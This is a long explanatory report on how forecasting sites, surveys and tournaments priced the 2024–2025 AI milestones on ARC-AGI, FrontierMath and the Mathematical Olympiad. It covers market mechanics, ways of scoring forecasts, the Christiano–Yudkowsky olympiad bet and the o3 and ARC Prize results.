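# How forecasting platforms priced ARC-AGI, FrontierMath and an olympiad gold before the AI results of 2024 and 2025

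## The three milestones and how to read a forecast of them

Forecasting platforms are websites where people estimate the probability of a future event, the date it will happen, or the score somebody will reach. Some are markets, where users trade contracts for money or a token currency. Others combine users' individual estimates. Metaculus, which has thousands of forecasters, lists artificial intelligence among its main subjects. In 2024 and 2025, three AI milestones drew forecasts on several platforms at once: a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles; a high score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems; and a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual contest for school students.

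On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented its o3 model and the model's scores on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath. In July 2025, AI developers reported how their systems had done on that year's olympiad. Comparing the crowds' forecasts with these results takes some care, because a "high score" can mean several things and a price of 40% on one site arises differently from a median of 40% on another.

Both results came from reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a reward for correct answers) to work through a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are examples. Most of the evidence that made the three milestones look distant in 2024 came from older models, which answered more or less directly.

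### ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he argued that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills, and that skill at a task it could practise for tells us little. Each puzzle therefore follows its own unstated rule. The test-taker sees a few pairs of input and output grids and has to infer the rule that turns one into the other. In one of Chollet's examples, the input contains several small shapes and the output is the shape that appears most often. The test-taker then gets a new input and must build the output from scratch, choosing its height, its width and the colour of every cell. An attempt fails if any cell is wrong. Chollet first allowed three attempts, but the rules now allow two.

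ARC-AGI tasks require only basic knowledge of what counts as an object, small numbers, symmetry, and inside and outside. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) point out in *ARC Prize 2024* that children typically have this knowledge before the age of four. Two people who tried the private test tasks scored 97% and 98%.

In the first public ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, the winning program scored 20% through a brute-force search of combinations of hand-written operations. Four years later the record was only 33%. OpenAI's GPT-3 had scored zero, and newer language models did little better when Chollet and colleagues prompted them directly: GPT-4o scored 5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14%, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, 18%. Chollet and colleagues argued that an ordinary language model relates a new situation to those in its training data but stays fixed after training, so it cannot adapt to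 an unfamiliar rule. On this view, more scale would not help, and a forecaster who accepted it had good reason to expect a high score to be years away.

The same report gave reasons for doubt. The 2020 entries combined would have solved 49% of the private tasks, so roughly half of the test was open to crude search. Chollet and colleagues also estimated that an existing method, in which a language model writes and debugs thousands of candidate programs, could reach 85% by trying about 100 million programs per task. They put the cost at millions of dollars, so budget was part of what kept the field below 85%.

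A bet on "85% on ARC-AGI" and a bet on the ARC grand prize were bets on different events, because the benchmark had two scoreboards. The $600,000 grand prize was for the first team to score 85% on the 100 private tasks with open-source code, running on a single graphics processor for under twelve hours with no internet access. A separate public leaderboard accepted commercial models, used a different set of 100 "semi-private" tasks, and allowed up to $10,000 of computing per entry, about a thousand times as much as the prize allowed. A company's closed model could pass 85% there without winning the prize. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on a later version of the benchmark, reports that no team claimed the prize in 2024 or in 2025, when the competition had moved to the harder ARC-AGI-2.

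### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath in November 2024. It consists of several hundred unpublished problems by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI estimates in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* that a typical problem would take a researcher in the right field several hours. The model submits its answer as a short Python function, and the answer must be checkable by computer, so it is usually an integer or an exact expression. There is no partial credit. Lucky guesses are very rare because the answers tend to be large or complicated.

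One of the public sample problems builds on Artin's primitive root conjecture. When the powers of 2 are divided by 5, the remainders cycle through 2, 4, 3 and 1, which are all the possible nonzero remainders. When they are divided by 7, the remainders cycle through only 2, 4 and 1, half of the possible nonzero remainders. The conjecture is about how often, among all primes, the cycle includes every nonzero remainder. To solve a problem like this, a model has to know specialised theory, see how it applies and complete a long calculation to reach one exact value.

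PC Gamer's *A new math benchmark just dropped* reported that the leading models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath's problems at launch, although they did well on older mathematics tests. The low score and the hours of expert labour made FrontierMath look like a test that would last.

FrontierMath's problems varied in difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Research-level problems are in Tier 4, which was added later. A jump from 2% to 25%, roughly what OpenAI announced for o3, could therefore come from the easier problems. Some problems also contained errors. Epoch AI first estimated that 7% were faulty, but in June 2026 it released a version that corrected errors in 42%. Scores and forecasts from 2024 and 2025 refer to the uncorrected set. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has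 exclusive access to part of it, which gave some forecasters another reason to discount its scores.

### The olympiad

IMO contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Human experts mark each solution from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42. About half of the contestants win medals, and roughly the top 8% win gold. According to Epoch AI's preview of the 2025 contest, gold has taken five complete solutions out of six in most recent years, though four were enough in three of the past ten.

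The contest rewards proof, so a contestant who finds the right number without proving it gets at most one point. In Problem 6 of the 2024 paper, which very few contestants solved, the task was to prove that every function with a certain property also has a second one. A natural first step is to show that such a function never takes the same value twice. The proof then establishes several more general facts of that kind, each relying on the earlier ones, and a contestant loses marks for a gap in any of them.

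Language models were poor at writing proofs because reinforcement learning needs an easy way to tell good answers from bad ones. A short final answer is much easier to check than a page of argument, so the models first became good at problems with checkable answers. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an early 2025 essay by a former IMO silver medallist, notes that OpenAI reported a score of 32% on FrontierMath for o3-mini, but the essayist could not get the model to solve a single recent olympiad problem. Success on one of the mathematics milestones was therefore weak evidence about the other. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, the AI system that had come closest to gold by the end of 2024, avoided this difficulty by writing its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer verify them.

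A gold medal is also an odd thing to forecast, because the cutoff depends on how well that year's human contestants do and the number of problems an AI can solve depends on which ones the organisers choose. A forecast that AI would win gold in 2025 was therefore partly a forecast of the problem selection.

### Where the numbers come from

A forecast can only be interpreted alongside its resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how the question is settled. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, a market on the 2025 contest, accepted proofs in ordinary or formal language but held the AI to the human time limit. AlphaProof had taken days over the 2024 problems, so it would have failed under that rule whatever its score. One trader commented that real-money markets stood near 30% while Manifold stood near 70%. Another replied that the real-money contracts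 were probably about open-source AI only, in which case the two prices did not conflict.

Metaculus collects forecasts without any trading. A user enters a probability or, for a question about a date or a quantity, a whole distribution. The site publishes the median of these entries, with more weight on recent ones, as the community prediction. For dates and quantities it also gives the quartiles. On Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%*, which concerned ARC-AGI, a stored copy from 3 January 2025 shows a median of 13 July 2025 and quartiles of 5 February 2025 and 2 February 2026. This means the community prediction put a quarter of the probability before the first quartile date, half between the two, and a quarter after the second. Only eleven people had forecast, so two or three changes of mind could have moved the median by months. Metaculus has also published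 a "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to users with good records and pushes the result towards the extremes, so an old figure credited to the site may be either one.

Manifold is a play-money market. According to EA Forum's *Manifold Markets*, users could turn its currency, mana (Ṁ), into charitable donations but not into cash. A YES share pays 1 if the event happens, and a NO share pays 1 if it does not. Traders mostly deal with an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of both kinds of share and sets the price by formula. Manifold's *Maniswap* starts from a simple version of this formula, which the site then modifies. In the simple version, if the pool holds *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares, the program keeps *y* × *n* constant, and the price of YES is *n* / (*y* + *n*).

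Suppose the pool has 3 YES and 2 NO shares, so the product is 6 and the price is 2/5, or 40%. A trader spends 1 on YES. The program turns the money into one share of each kind, making 4 YES and 3 NO, then gives the trader two YES shares to bring the product back to 6. The pool now has 2 YES and 3 NO, and the price is 60%. In a pool a hundred times larger, the same purchase would move the price from 40% to about 40.2%. How far one trader can move a Manifold price therefore depends on the size of the pool, and even a busy market may have a small pool. Manifold explains that past trades on yes/no questions do not change the pool's ability to absorb the next trade, because they only lock up the shares of earlier buyers.

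Polymarket is a real-money market without such a program. Traders post offers to each other, and when one bids $0.60 for YES and another bids $0.40 for NO, the site turns the combined dollar into one share of each. The site displays the midpoint between the highest offer to buy (the bid) and the lowest offer to sell (the ask). With a bid of $0.34 and an ask of $0.40, the page shows 37%, although a buyer would pay $0.40. If the gap exceeds $0.10, the page shows the price of the last trade, which may be old. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, found the widest gaps on the cheapest contracts and attributed them to a shortage of traders willing to quote prices. A Polymarket price of 3% is therefore a rough figure.

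Surveys and expert panels ask each person for a number and report the median. If five panellists answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median is 5%, and it would still be 5% if the highest answer were 99%. The average would rise from 17.6% to 25.4%. A market gives more weight to confident people, because they can keep buying. A survey's result also doesn't reflect anything that happens after the last answer.

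### Three ways to measure a miss

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If an event happens after a forecast of 2.3%, the score is (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95. After a forecast of 8.6%, it is (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84. The two scores are close, which is a known weakness of the Brier score for forecasts near 0% or 100%. A commenter on *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus* complained that it hardly distinguishes someone who was 97% sure of the wrong thing from someone who was 99.999% sure of it.

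Surprise, measured in bits, does distinguish them. It is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Calling one coin toss correctly has a surprise of one bit, and calling two in a row has a surprise of two. The 2.3% forecast gives 5.4 bits, between five and six correct calls in a row, and the 8.6% forecast gives 3.5. The difference of 1.9 bits means that the second forecaster considered the event nearly four times as likely as the first did. The commenter's pair gives 5.1 and 16.6 bits.

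For a date forecast, the natural measure is the outcome's percentile in the crowd's distribution. If the first qualifying score had come on 1 May 2025, for example, it would have fallen 85 days into the 158 between the lower quartile and the median of the Metaculus forecast above. Assuming the probability is spread evenly over that stretch, this is about the 38th percentile, a little earlier than the crowd expected but not a serious error. An outcome at the 2nd percentile would be a serious underprediction of progress. If the upper quartile passes without the event, the crowd expected it too soon.

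The error in a score forecast is the result minus the median forecast, which is simple to calculate if everybody agrees on the result. On FrontierMath, however, OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini and Epoch AI measured 11% for the same model. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, attributed the gap largely to the much longer reasoning time in OpenAI's runs, which the public version of the model did not offer. A median forecast of 20% would have been 12 points too low by OpenAI's figure and 9 points too high by Epoch AI's, and only the resolution criteria can settle which figure applies.

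None of these measures can show from one event that a crowd was badly calibrated. A crowd is calibrated if, across many forecasts, the things it rates at 5% happen about 5% of the time. A perfectly calibrated crowd that gave 2.3% to each of forty unrelated events would have a 61% chance of seeing at least one of them happen. Hindsight makes calibration harder to judge, because people remember the milestones that were reached early and seldom go back to the ones that were not. Three surprises also don't count as three separate pieces of evidence if they share a cause, and the same advance in reasoning models lay behind much of the progress on all three milestones here. One event can still favour one forecaster over another. If one group gave an outcome 8.6%, another gave it 2.3%, and it happened, that is evidence for the first group by a factor of 3.7.

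### Repricing speed and undated prices

Repricing is the change in a market price after new information. Its size is the difference between the last price before the news and the level at which trading settles afterwards. Its duration can be measured as the time from the announcement until the price has covered half of that distance. If a market goes from 40% to 90%, the duration ends when the price first reaches 65%. This calculation needs time-stamped trades and a firm time for the news, and rumours can distort it by moving the price early. Traders may also stop well short of 100% after a success because they are unsure that it meets the rules. A Metaculus median moves more slowly because it changes only as individual users return to update their forecasts, so its speed is not comparable with that of a market.

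The larger obstacle is missing data. Many of the Manifold prices survive only in archived copies of the market page, and a copy's storage date may not be the date of its price. The copy of the 2025 gold-medal market has a storage date of 13 September 2025, about two months after the contest and more than three weeks after the market was due to close. Yet it shows the market still open at 52%, with 216 traders and Ṁ150,000 of trading. In the comments, one user gives the current price as 63% and another as about 70%. The latest dated event mentioned there is a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 on 2 April 2025, and nobody mentions an olympiad result. The 52% price therefore almost certainly dates from between April and mid-July 2025.

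Copies like this one can still be put in order. Trading volume only accumulates, so if two copies show the same market, the one with more volume is later. A copy also can't be older than the newest event mentioned in its comments. These clues often show whether a price came before or after a piece of news, but seldom the exact day. Two such copies from either side of an announcement show how much the price changed, but not how quickly. A price that can't be dated any other way has to be recorded as coming from an "undated copy".

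## Forecasts of an olympiad gold made between 2021 and early 2024

People who asked in 2025 whether forecasters had "again" underpredicted AI could point to an earlier miss. In the summer of 2022, it became clear that forecasters had underpredicted AI performance on MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests.

### The MATH benchmark

In August 2021 the best AI system solved 6.9% of the problems in the MATH benchmark. That month Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had created MATH, opened a contest for professional forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probability estimates. They predicted the best score any AI system would have on MATH and three other benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes.

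The crowd's central estimate for MATH was 12.7% for 2022 and 52% for 2025. The 2025 figure surprised Steinhardt, who wrote that he wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%. On 30 June 2022, Google published a score of 50.3%, nearly matching the crowd's 2025 forecast three years early. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) placed the result in the far tail of the crowd's distribution.

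The miss was partly due to chance, because Google's paper, which raised the record from about 7%, came out on the day the question resolved. Had it come out a day later, the official result would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The forecast for 2025 is better evidence of underprediction, because a shift of a few days would not have made it accurate.

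Steinhardt also considered whether the Hypermind forecasters were careless. Their interface limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which may have made them look too confident. But he had separately paid about $2,500 for an unrestricted forecast of MATH in 2026 from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. The group had given only about a one-in-four chance that any system would beat the 50.3% score even by 2026. A commenter on Steinhardt's review suggested that forecasters should have looked at how scores on other new benchmarks had changed. The best result on LAMBADA, a language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication.

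The crowd overestimated progress on recognising deliberately distorted images, but underestimated progress on two other benchmarks. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, it predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Results on a video-recognition benchmark were also somewhat better than predicted.

Alexander Wei, then a doctoral student of Steinhardt's, had been more pessimistic than the contest crowd. When he announced OpenAI's gold-level olympiad result in July 2025, he recalled that Steinhardt had asked him in 2021 to forecast AI progress in mathematics up to that month. Wei had predicted 30% on MATH and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Google's system passed 30% within a year. Wei's account deserves less weight than a forecast published at the time, because he gave it after the event, in an announcement that a low forecast made more impressive. But it fits Steinhardt's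 account of 2021, when at least one person told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

Forecasts of progress on MATH were more accurate in the second year. By June 2023 the record was 69.6%. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), this was the 41st percentile of the forecast he had registered in July 2022, so he had expected slightly more progress than occurred. Metaculus forecasters had made a very similar but slightly more optimistic prediction. Hypermind's crowd did well on MATH but was again far too low on MMLU. Some forecasters had corrected themselves after one bad miss, although their task was also easier because they were predicting the next step from 50% rather than the first large jump.

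### Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16%

The best-known early forecasts of an olympiad gold came from a November 2021 debate between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano thought AI progress mostly follows smooth trends, while Yudkowsky thought it can break from them without much warning. They wanted a concrete prediction on which they differed, and found one in the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins olympiad gold with formal proofs.

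Christiano at first thought the challenge was significantly more than five years away, and he put the probability of a win in 2024 at about 1%. Another participant then mentioned that the Metaculus forecast was about 8% for a win by 2025. Yudkowsky answered that his own probability was at least 16%, which he later described as doubling the Metaculus figure. He acknowledged that he hadn't looked at any measures of progress in theorem proving.

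Christiano went through the olympiads from 2011 to 2020 and imagined how a very strong automated prover would do on each paper. Gold looked winnable on two, difficult but possible on four, and out of reach on four. He had underestimated how often four complete solutions are enough for gold, and he raised his probability from under 4% to 8%.

In February 2022, after OpenAI announced a program that had proved a few olympiad problems, Christiano (2022) set out the two forecasts publicly in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave 8% to a gold at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025 by an AI that existed before the contest and worked under the Grand Challenge's time limits. He gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of them. He counted problem 6 as the hardest, but would use problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. He gave perhaps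 20% to a bronze or silver, for which Yudkowsky would get no credit.

The two numbers differ because an AI could win gold by luck, if the contest included enough problems of types that are hard for people and easy for machines, such as much of geometry and many equations in whole numbers. A former silver medallist who had served on the jury of another elite contest argued in the comments that Christiano had made the gap too small. The commenter pointed out that the five easiest problems in 2015 included two geometry problems that a computer could solve by brute calculation, a whole-number equation and a functional equation. A specialised program might have scored 35 points that year without being close to able to solve problem 6.

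At the time, one commenter put the chance at 30%, higher than Yudkowsky's 16%, and another thought most people working in deep learning would go above 16%. Christiano guessed that academics in AI would mostly side with him.

He later explained his 8% forecast in a comment on a Manifold market about the bet. He wrote that he had started too low because people overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field (he had been an olympiad contestant) and because Yudkowsky had picked out the prediction he most disagreed with. He then kept his final figure low because he wanted to stay consistent with his first guess. But he also judged that progress in AI mathematics over the following years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, so he did not attribute the whole error to bias.

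### Why the disagreement was worth one bit

Christiano proposed that Yudkowsky should get one bit of credit if an AI won gold. Christiano's forecast was 8% and Yudkowsky's was 16%, so a gold would give Christiano a surprise of log₂(1/0.08) = 3.64 bits and Yudkowsky log₂(1/0.16) = 2.64 bits. The credit is the difference, which is one bit because 16% is twice 8%. Without a gold, Christiano's surprise would be log₂(1/0.92) = 0.12 bits and Yudkowsky's log₂(1/0.84) = 0.25 bits, so Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit.

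An observer who trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally before the result would then multiply the trust in each by the probability he gave to what happened. A gold would change the balance from 1:1 to 2:1 in Yudkowsky's favour, while no gold would change it to 0.92:0.84, or about 1.1:1, in Christiano's favour.

The payoffs are lopsided because both men thought a gold unlikely. If Christiano's 8% was correct, his expected gain was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits. If Yudkowsky's 16% was correct, his expected gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. On average, this one question could do very little to show who was the better forecaster, and Christiano wrote that a larger set of bets would have been preferable. If Christiano had forecast one third and Yudkowsky two thirds, a gold would still have earned Yudkowsky one bit, but no gold would have earned Christiano one bit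 too.

Even the one bit depends on exactly what each man predicted. Yudkowsky had said "at least" 16%, and a higher figure would have scored more. Christiano invited him to raise the number, then treated it as exactly 16%. The two also described different events. Yudkowsky originally claimed that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, and an AI might demonstrate it on held-out past olympiad problems. Christiano's version required a system ready before the contest. He wrote in 2025 that he would have said 10% if attempts on that year's paper had counted until December. A forecast of 16% scores log₂(1.6), or 0.68 bits, against a forecast of 10%.

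A reader objected that doubling one's trust in Yudkowsky over a single question would be far too much, since neither man had put much work into the forecast. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage about weights into a footnote. He thought the implications for AI generally were more important, and said a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

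### Austin Chen's market

Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, turned the bet into a market in the comments on Christiano's post. The market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would resolve to YES if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. The price was therefore partly a forecast of how the two would interpret their own exchange, in which they had not quite agreed on the event they were betting on.

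One early trader reported pushing the price down from 58% to 40%. Even 40% was five times Christiano's probability and two and a half times Yudkowsky's. The trader considered NO at that price "a steal on the merits" but complained that the money would be stuck for years.

The complaint helps to explain the high price. At a market price of 40%, a NO share costs 0.60. For somebody who shares Christiano's 8% estimate, it is worth 0.92 on average, an expected gain of 53%, or roughly 11 or 12% a year over almost four years. If the price falls to 20%, a NO share costs 0.80 and the expected gain drops to 15%, or under 4% a year. Traders can easily find better uses for their mana, so a distant market may stay well above 8% even if most of its users think 8% is right. Chen acknowledged the problem and listed possible remedies, including interest-free loans on small bets.

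The market's wording was also unclear. The original title used "by 2025", which some could read as covering only the contests up to 2024. It was changed to "by the end of 2025" on 25 July 2024, according to Manifold's page. An earlier update had limited the qualifying contests to those of 2023, 2024 and 2025. In the comments, traders asked whether the AI had to work in a formal language and whether old olympiad papers would count.

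The trader's remark about 58% and 40% remains the best evidence of the market price in this period. One stored copy of the page shows 45%, but its comments refer to o3-mini, a 2025 model, so that price cannot date from spring 2024. Opinion among followers of the bet had shifted by spring 2024. In April a commenter on Christiano's post wrote that Yudkowsky seemed on track to win, because a combination of AI methods had solved 27 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, against an average of 25.9 for human gold medallists. This was strong evidence about geometry, which Christiano had always expected AI to master first, but it had little bearing on the other kinds of problem a gold requires.

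### Metaculus on an open-source gold

Metaculus opened the question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* on 8 March 2021. It concerns the date of the first olympiad gold by an AI whose code is public. The figures that Yudkowsky heard in a November 2021 discussion, an 8% chance by 2025 and a median of 2039, almost certainly came from this question. Another participant suspected that most forecasters had overlooked the open-source condition and would have chosen later dates if they had noticed it. If so, the community prediction mixed forecasts for any AI with forecasts for an open-source AI, and the 8% is not an exact estimate for either.

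The MATH result of June 2022 barely changed the forecast date for an olympiad gold. A commenter on Steinhardt's first review, a mathematician hoping for another decade of work, was surprised at how little the date had shifted and wondered whether too few people were forecasting. A copy archived in October 2024 shows a median of July 2026, with quartiles of March 2025 and October 2028. The median had moved about thirteen years earlier in three years. The copy doesn't show how much of that change came before July 2024, when Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof's silver-level score.

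The median changed little after that. A copy of the Metaculus page stored in February 2025 has a median of 7 April 2026. It had 284 forecasters, only three more than the October copy, and a quarter of the probability lay before 4 February 2025, a date that had passed or was about to, so some of the forecasts were probably stale. In July 2025 a related Metaculus page, *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023), listed the open-source question with a median of 21 June 2026, slightly later than in February.

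These medians can't be scored directly against the golds of July 2025, because Metaculus required an open-source model and OpenAI and Google DeepMind won with closed ones. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a 2023 wager with Michael Vassar on similar conditions, but without the open-source requirement, so a closed model would count. The bettor kept the rule that the AI must attempt the most recent olympiad, which prevents it from succeeding on problems in its training data. The bettor thought that language models could already learn good intuitions about which step to try next, and that a better search method could build on them. Existing systems mostly threw away a failed attempt and started again. One commenter put the chance at 30 to 35%, on the stricter condition that the AI had never trained on past contest problems.

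### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The most careful early forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and had incentives to be accurate and to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views.

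By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of these were on AI benchmarks: the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading-comprehension test), and the date of an olympiad gold. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. The last column below is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

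| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Experts and superforecasters both underpredicted all four results, and the superforecasters were further off each time. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that assumes the results were independent, and better language models contributed to all of them. The real ratio is somewhere between 3.7 to 1, the figure for the olympiad question alone, and 65 to 1, probably nearer the lower end.

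The gap may have arisen because many superforecasters did not know about Google's latest result on MATH, or ran out of time to adjust to it. In the first stage of the tournament, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was 55%, although Google had just reached 50.3%. The record passed 55% within a year. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the later stage, and at least one participant cited the failure of the Hypermind crowd as a warning. Steinhardt suggested that the AI experts may have done better partly because they had already heard of Google's result.

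Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, while members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The experts' greater readiness to expect change did not always make them more accurate. The median climate expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the experts' overestimate was nearly twice as large.

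Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly. Giving low probabilities to change works well on such questions, and this habit probably helped the superforecasters match the experts overall. It also led them to give a 2.3% probability to an AI winning olympiad gold, which happened within three years.

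## ARC-AGI forecasts and the o3 result, June to December 2024

ARC-AGI drew wide attention later than MATH or the olympiad did. In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote that until recently most people in AI had barely known of the benchmark. That changed in June 2024, when Chollet and Mike Knoop, head of AI at the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize, with $1 million in prizes, including a grand prize then set at $500,000. Its slogan was "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can learn and do roughly whatever a person can. By late July, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus both had questions on how long the benchmark would remain unbeaten.

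### Greenblatt's answer to Chollet

Chollet explained his doubts about language models in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview released on launch day. He argued that the puzzles are simple and need very little knowledge, so a model that could learn a new rule from the examples in its prompt would do well on them. Children could solve the puzzles but models that knew far more could not, which he took as evidence that language models learn nothing while they answer.

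Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested this claim within days. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes how he gave GPT-4o each puzzle as both images and text, along with handwritten examples of careful reasoning, and asked it for a Python program that would carry out the hidden rule. He collected about 5,000 programs per puzzle, showed GPT-4o the output of the twelve most promising, and collected about 3,000 attempted corrections. He then submitted the three most common answers from the programs that reproduced all the example pairs.

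Greenblatt's method solved 50% of a sample of 100 tasks from the public evaluation set, with a standard error of about 5 points. The corrections accounted for 13 points of that score. Each time the number of programs doubled, the score rose by about 3 points, and Greenblatt estimated that the method would need about 2 million programs per puzzle to reach 70%. He spent six days and around $40,000 on the project.

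Greenblatt argued that anyone who accepted his result had to give up one of three claims: that scoring 50% requires at least a little learning on each puzzle, that picking the best of a few thousand programs is not learning, or that language models never learn while they answer. He rejected the last, because a few thousand random Python programs would almost never contain the right one, so GPT-4o must have got close to the rule from the examples alone. Commenters objected that a person had devised the strategy and that GPT-4o had probably seen the public tasks in training.

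They also disputed the "SoTA" (state of the art) in his title. He had compared his 50% with a record of 34%, but that record came from the private tasks, and the program that held it solved 52% of the public ones. Greenblatt replied that he wouldn't have claimed a record if he had known this.

The organisers dealt with the problem by opening the public leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, with a new semi-private set of tasks to check each score. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists Greenblatt's method at 42% on the public tasks and 43% on the semi-private ones. The winning program of 2020 fell from 39% to 17% between the two sets, which suggests that its rules fitted the public tasks too closely. Greenblatt's score held up, so his result was real progress, although 43% was below the 50% he first reported.

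The same confusion affected Manifold's *Will GPT4/Opus report >50% score on ARC in 2024?*. The title specified more than 50% and the description at least 50%, and traders argued over whether GPT-4o or Greenblatt's script had solved the tasks. The market's creator decided to follow the public leaderboard, where the score was 42%. An undated copy from after that decision shows a price of 28%. The 54 traders were betting on how the creator would settle the argument as well as on AI progress.

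Greenblatt also estimated a 70% chance that three top engineers could beat typical online crowd workers on the test tasks for under $100 per puzzle, given a year, $10 million of computing, and permission to train GPT-4o further. He gave a 35% chance that the same team could score 85%. He was 80% sure that the next generation of models would substantially raise the score.

### Scores through the autumn

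The best score on the private tasks rose quickly at first, from 34% in June (the organisers later gave this as 33%) to 46% by mid-September. The team behind it, MindsAI, used generated puzzles to adjust a language model during the test. On 17 September, ARC Prize (2024) raised the grand prize to $600,000 and said that existing approaches, including new models "that emulate human reasoning", were insufficient.

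That phrase referred to OpenAI's o1 models, released the same month. O1-preview scored 21% on the public tasks, against 9% for GPT-4o, but did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model. This looked disappointing for a new way of building models, and in late October ARC Prize's *Beat ARC-AGI Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (2024) said there was still a long way to go.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* (2024), however, discussed an OpenAI chart in which o1's accuracy on a mathematics contest rose by a steady amount each time the computing used to answer was multiplied by a given factor. The organisers noticed that Greenblatt's method behaved in nearly the same way, and they asked how far the relationship would continue. A forecaster who took that question seriously would have treated o1-preview's score as the start of a curve and asked what score OpenAI could reach with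 much more computing per puzzle.

When the contest closed on 10 November, MindsAI again held the private record, at 55.5%. The score had risen about 22 points in five months. At that rate, it would have reached 85% around the end of May 2025. This estimate is crude, because entrants to a new prize find the easy improvements first, but it gives a baseline for judging the crowds' forecasts.

The public leaderboard was no further ahead, despite its much larger computing budget. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub*, published on 18 December 2024 under the heading "AGI remains unsolved", reported a best score of 53.6% by Jeremy Berman. OpenAI presented o3 two days later.

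### What the crowds expected

On 14 June 2024, Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site run by the company Good Judgment, opened a question on what score the first-prize winner of that year's contest would get (*What will be the level of accuracy achieved*, 2024). The final crowd forecast came from 45 people, who had entered 370 forecasts in total.

| Winning score | Final forecast |
|---|---|
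| Under 40% | 0% |
| 40% to under 55% | 2% |
| 55% to under 70% | 94% |
| 70% to under 85% | 3% |
| 85% or more | 1% |

The correct answer was 40% to under 55%, a range the crowd had given a 2% probability, for a surprise of 5.6 bits. The forecasters had probably been watching the leaderboard, where MindsAI's 55.5% fell just inside the range they favoured. But MindsAI did not publish its code, so it could not win. First prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5% (ARC Prize, 2024), 1.5 percentage points below the favoured range. The crowd was nearly right about how well AI would do and right that nobody would reach 85% in the contest, but it was badly wrong about which entry would count.

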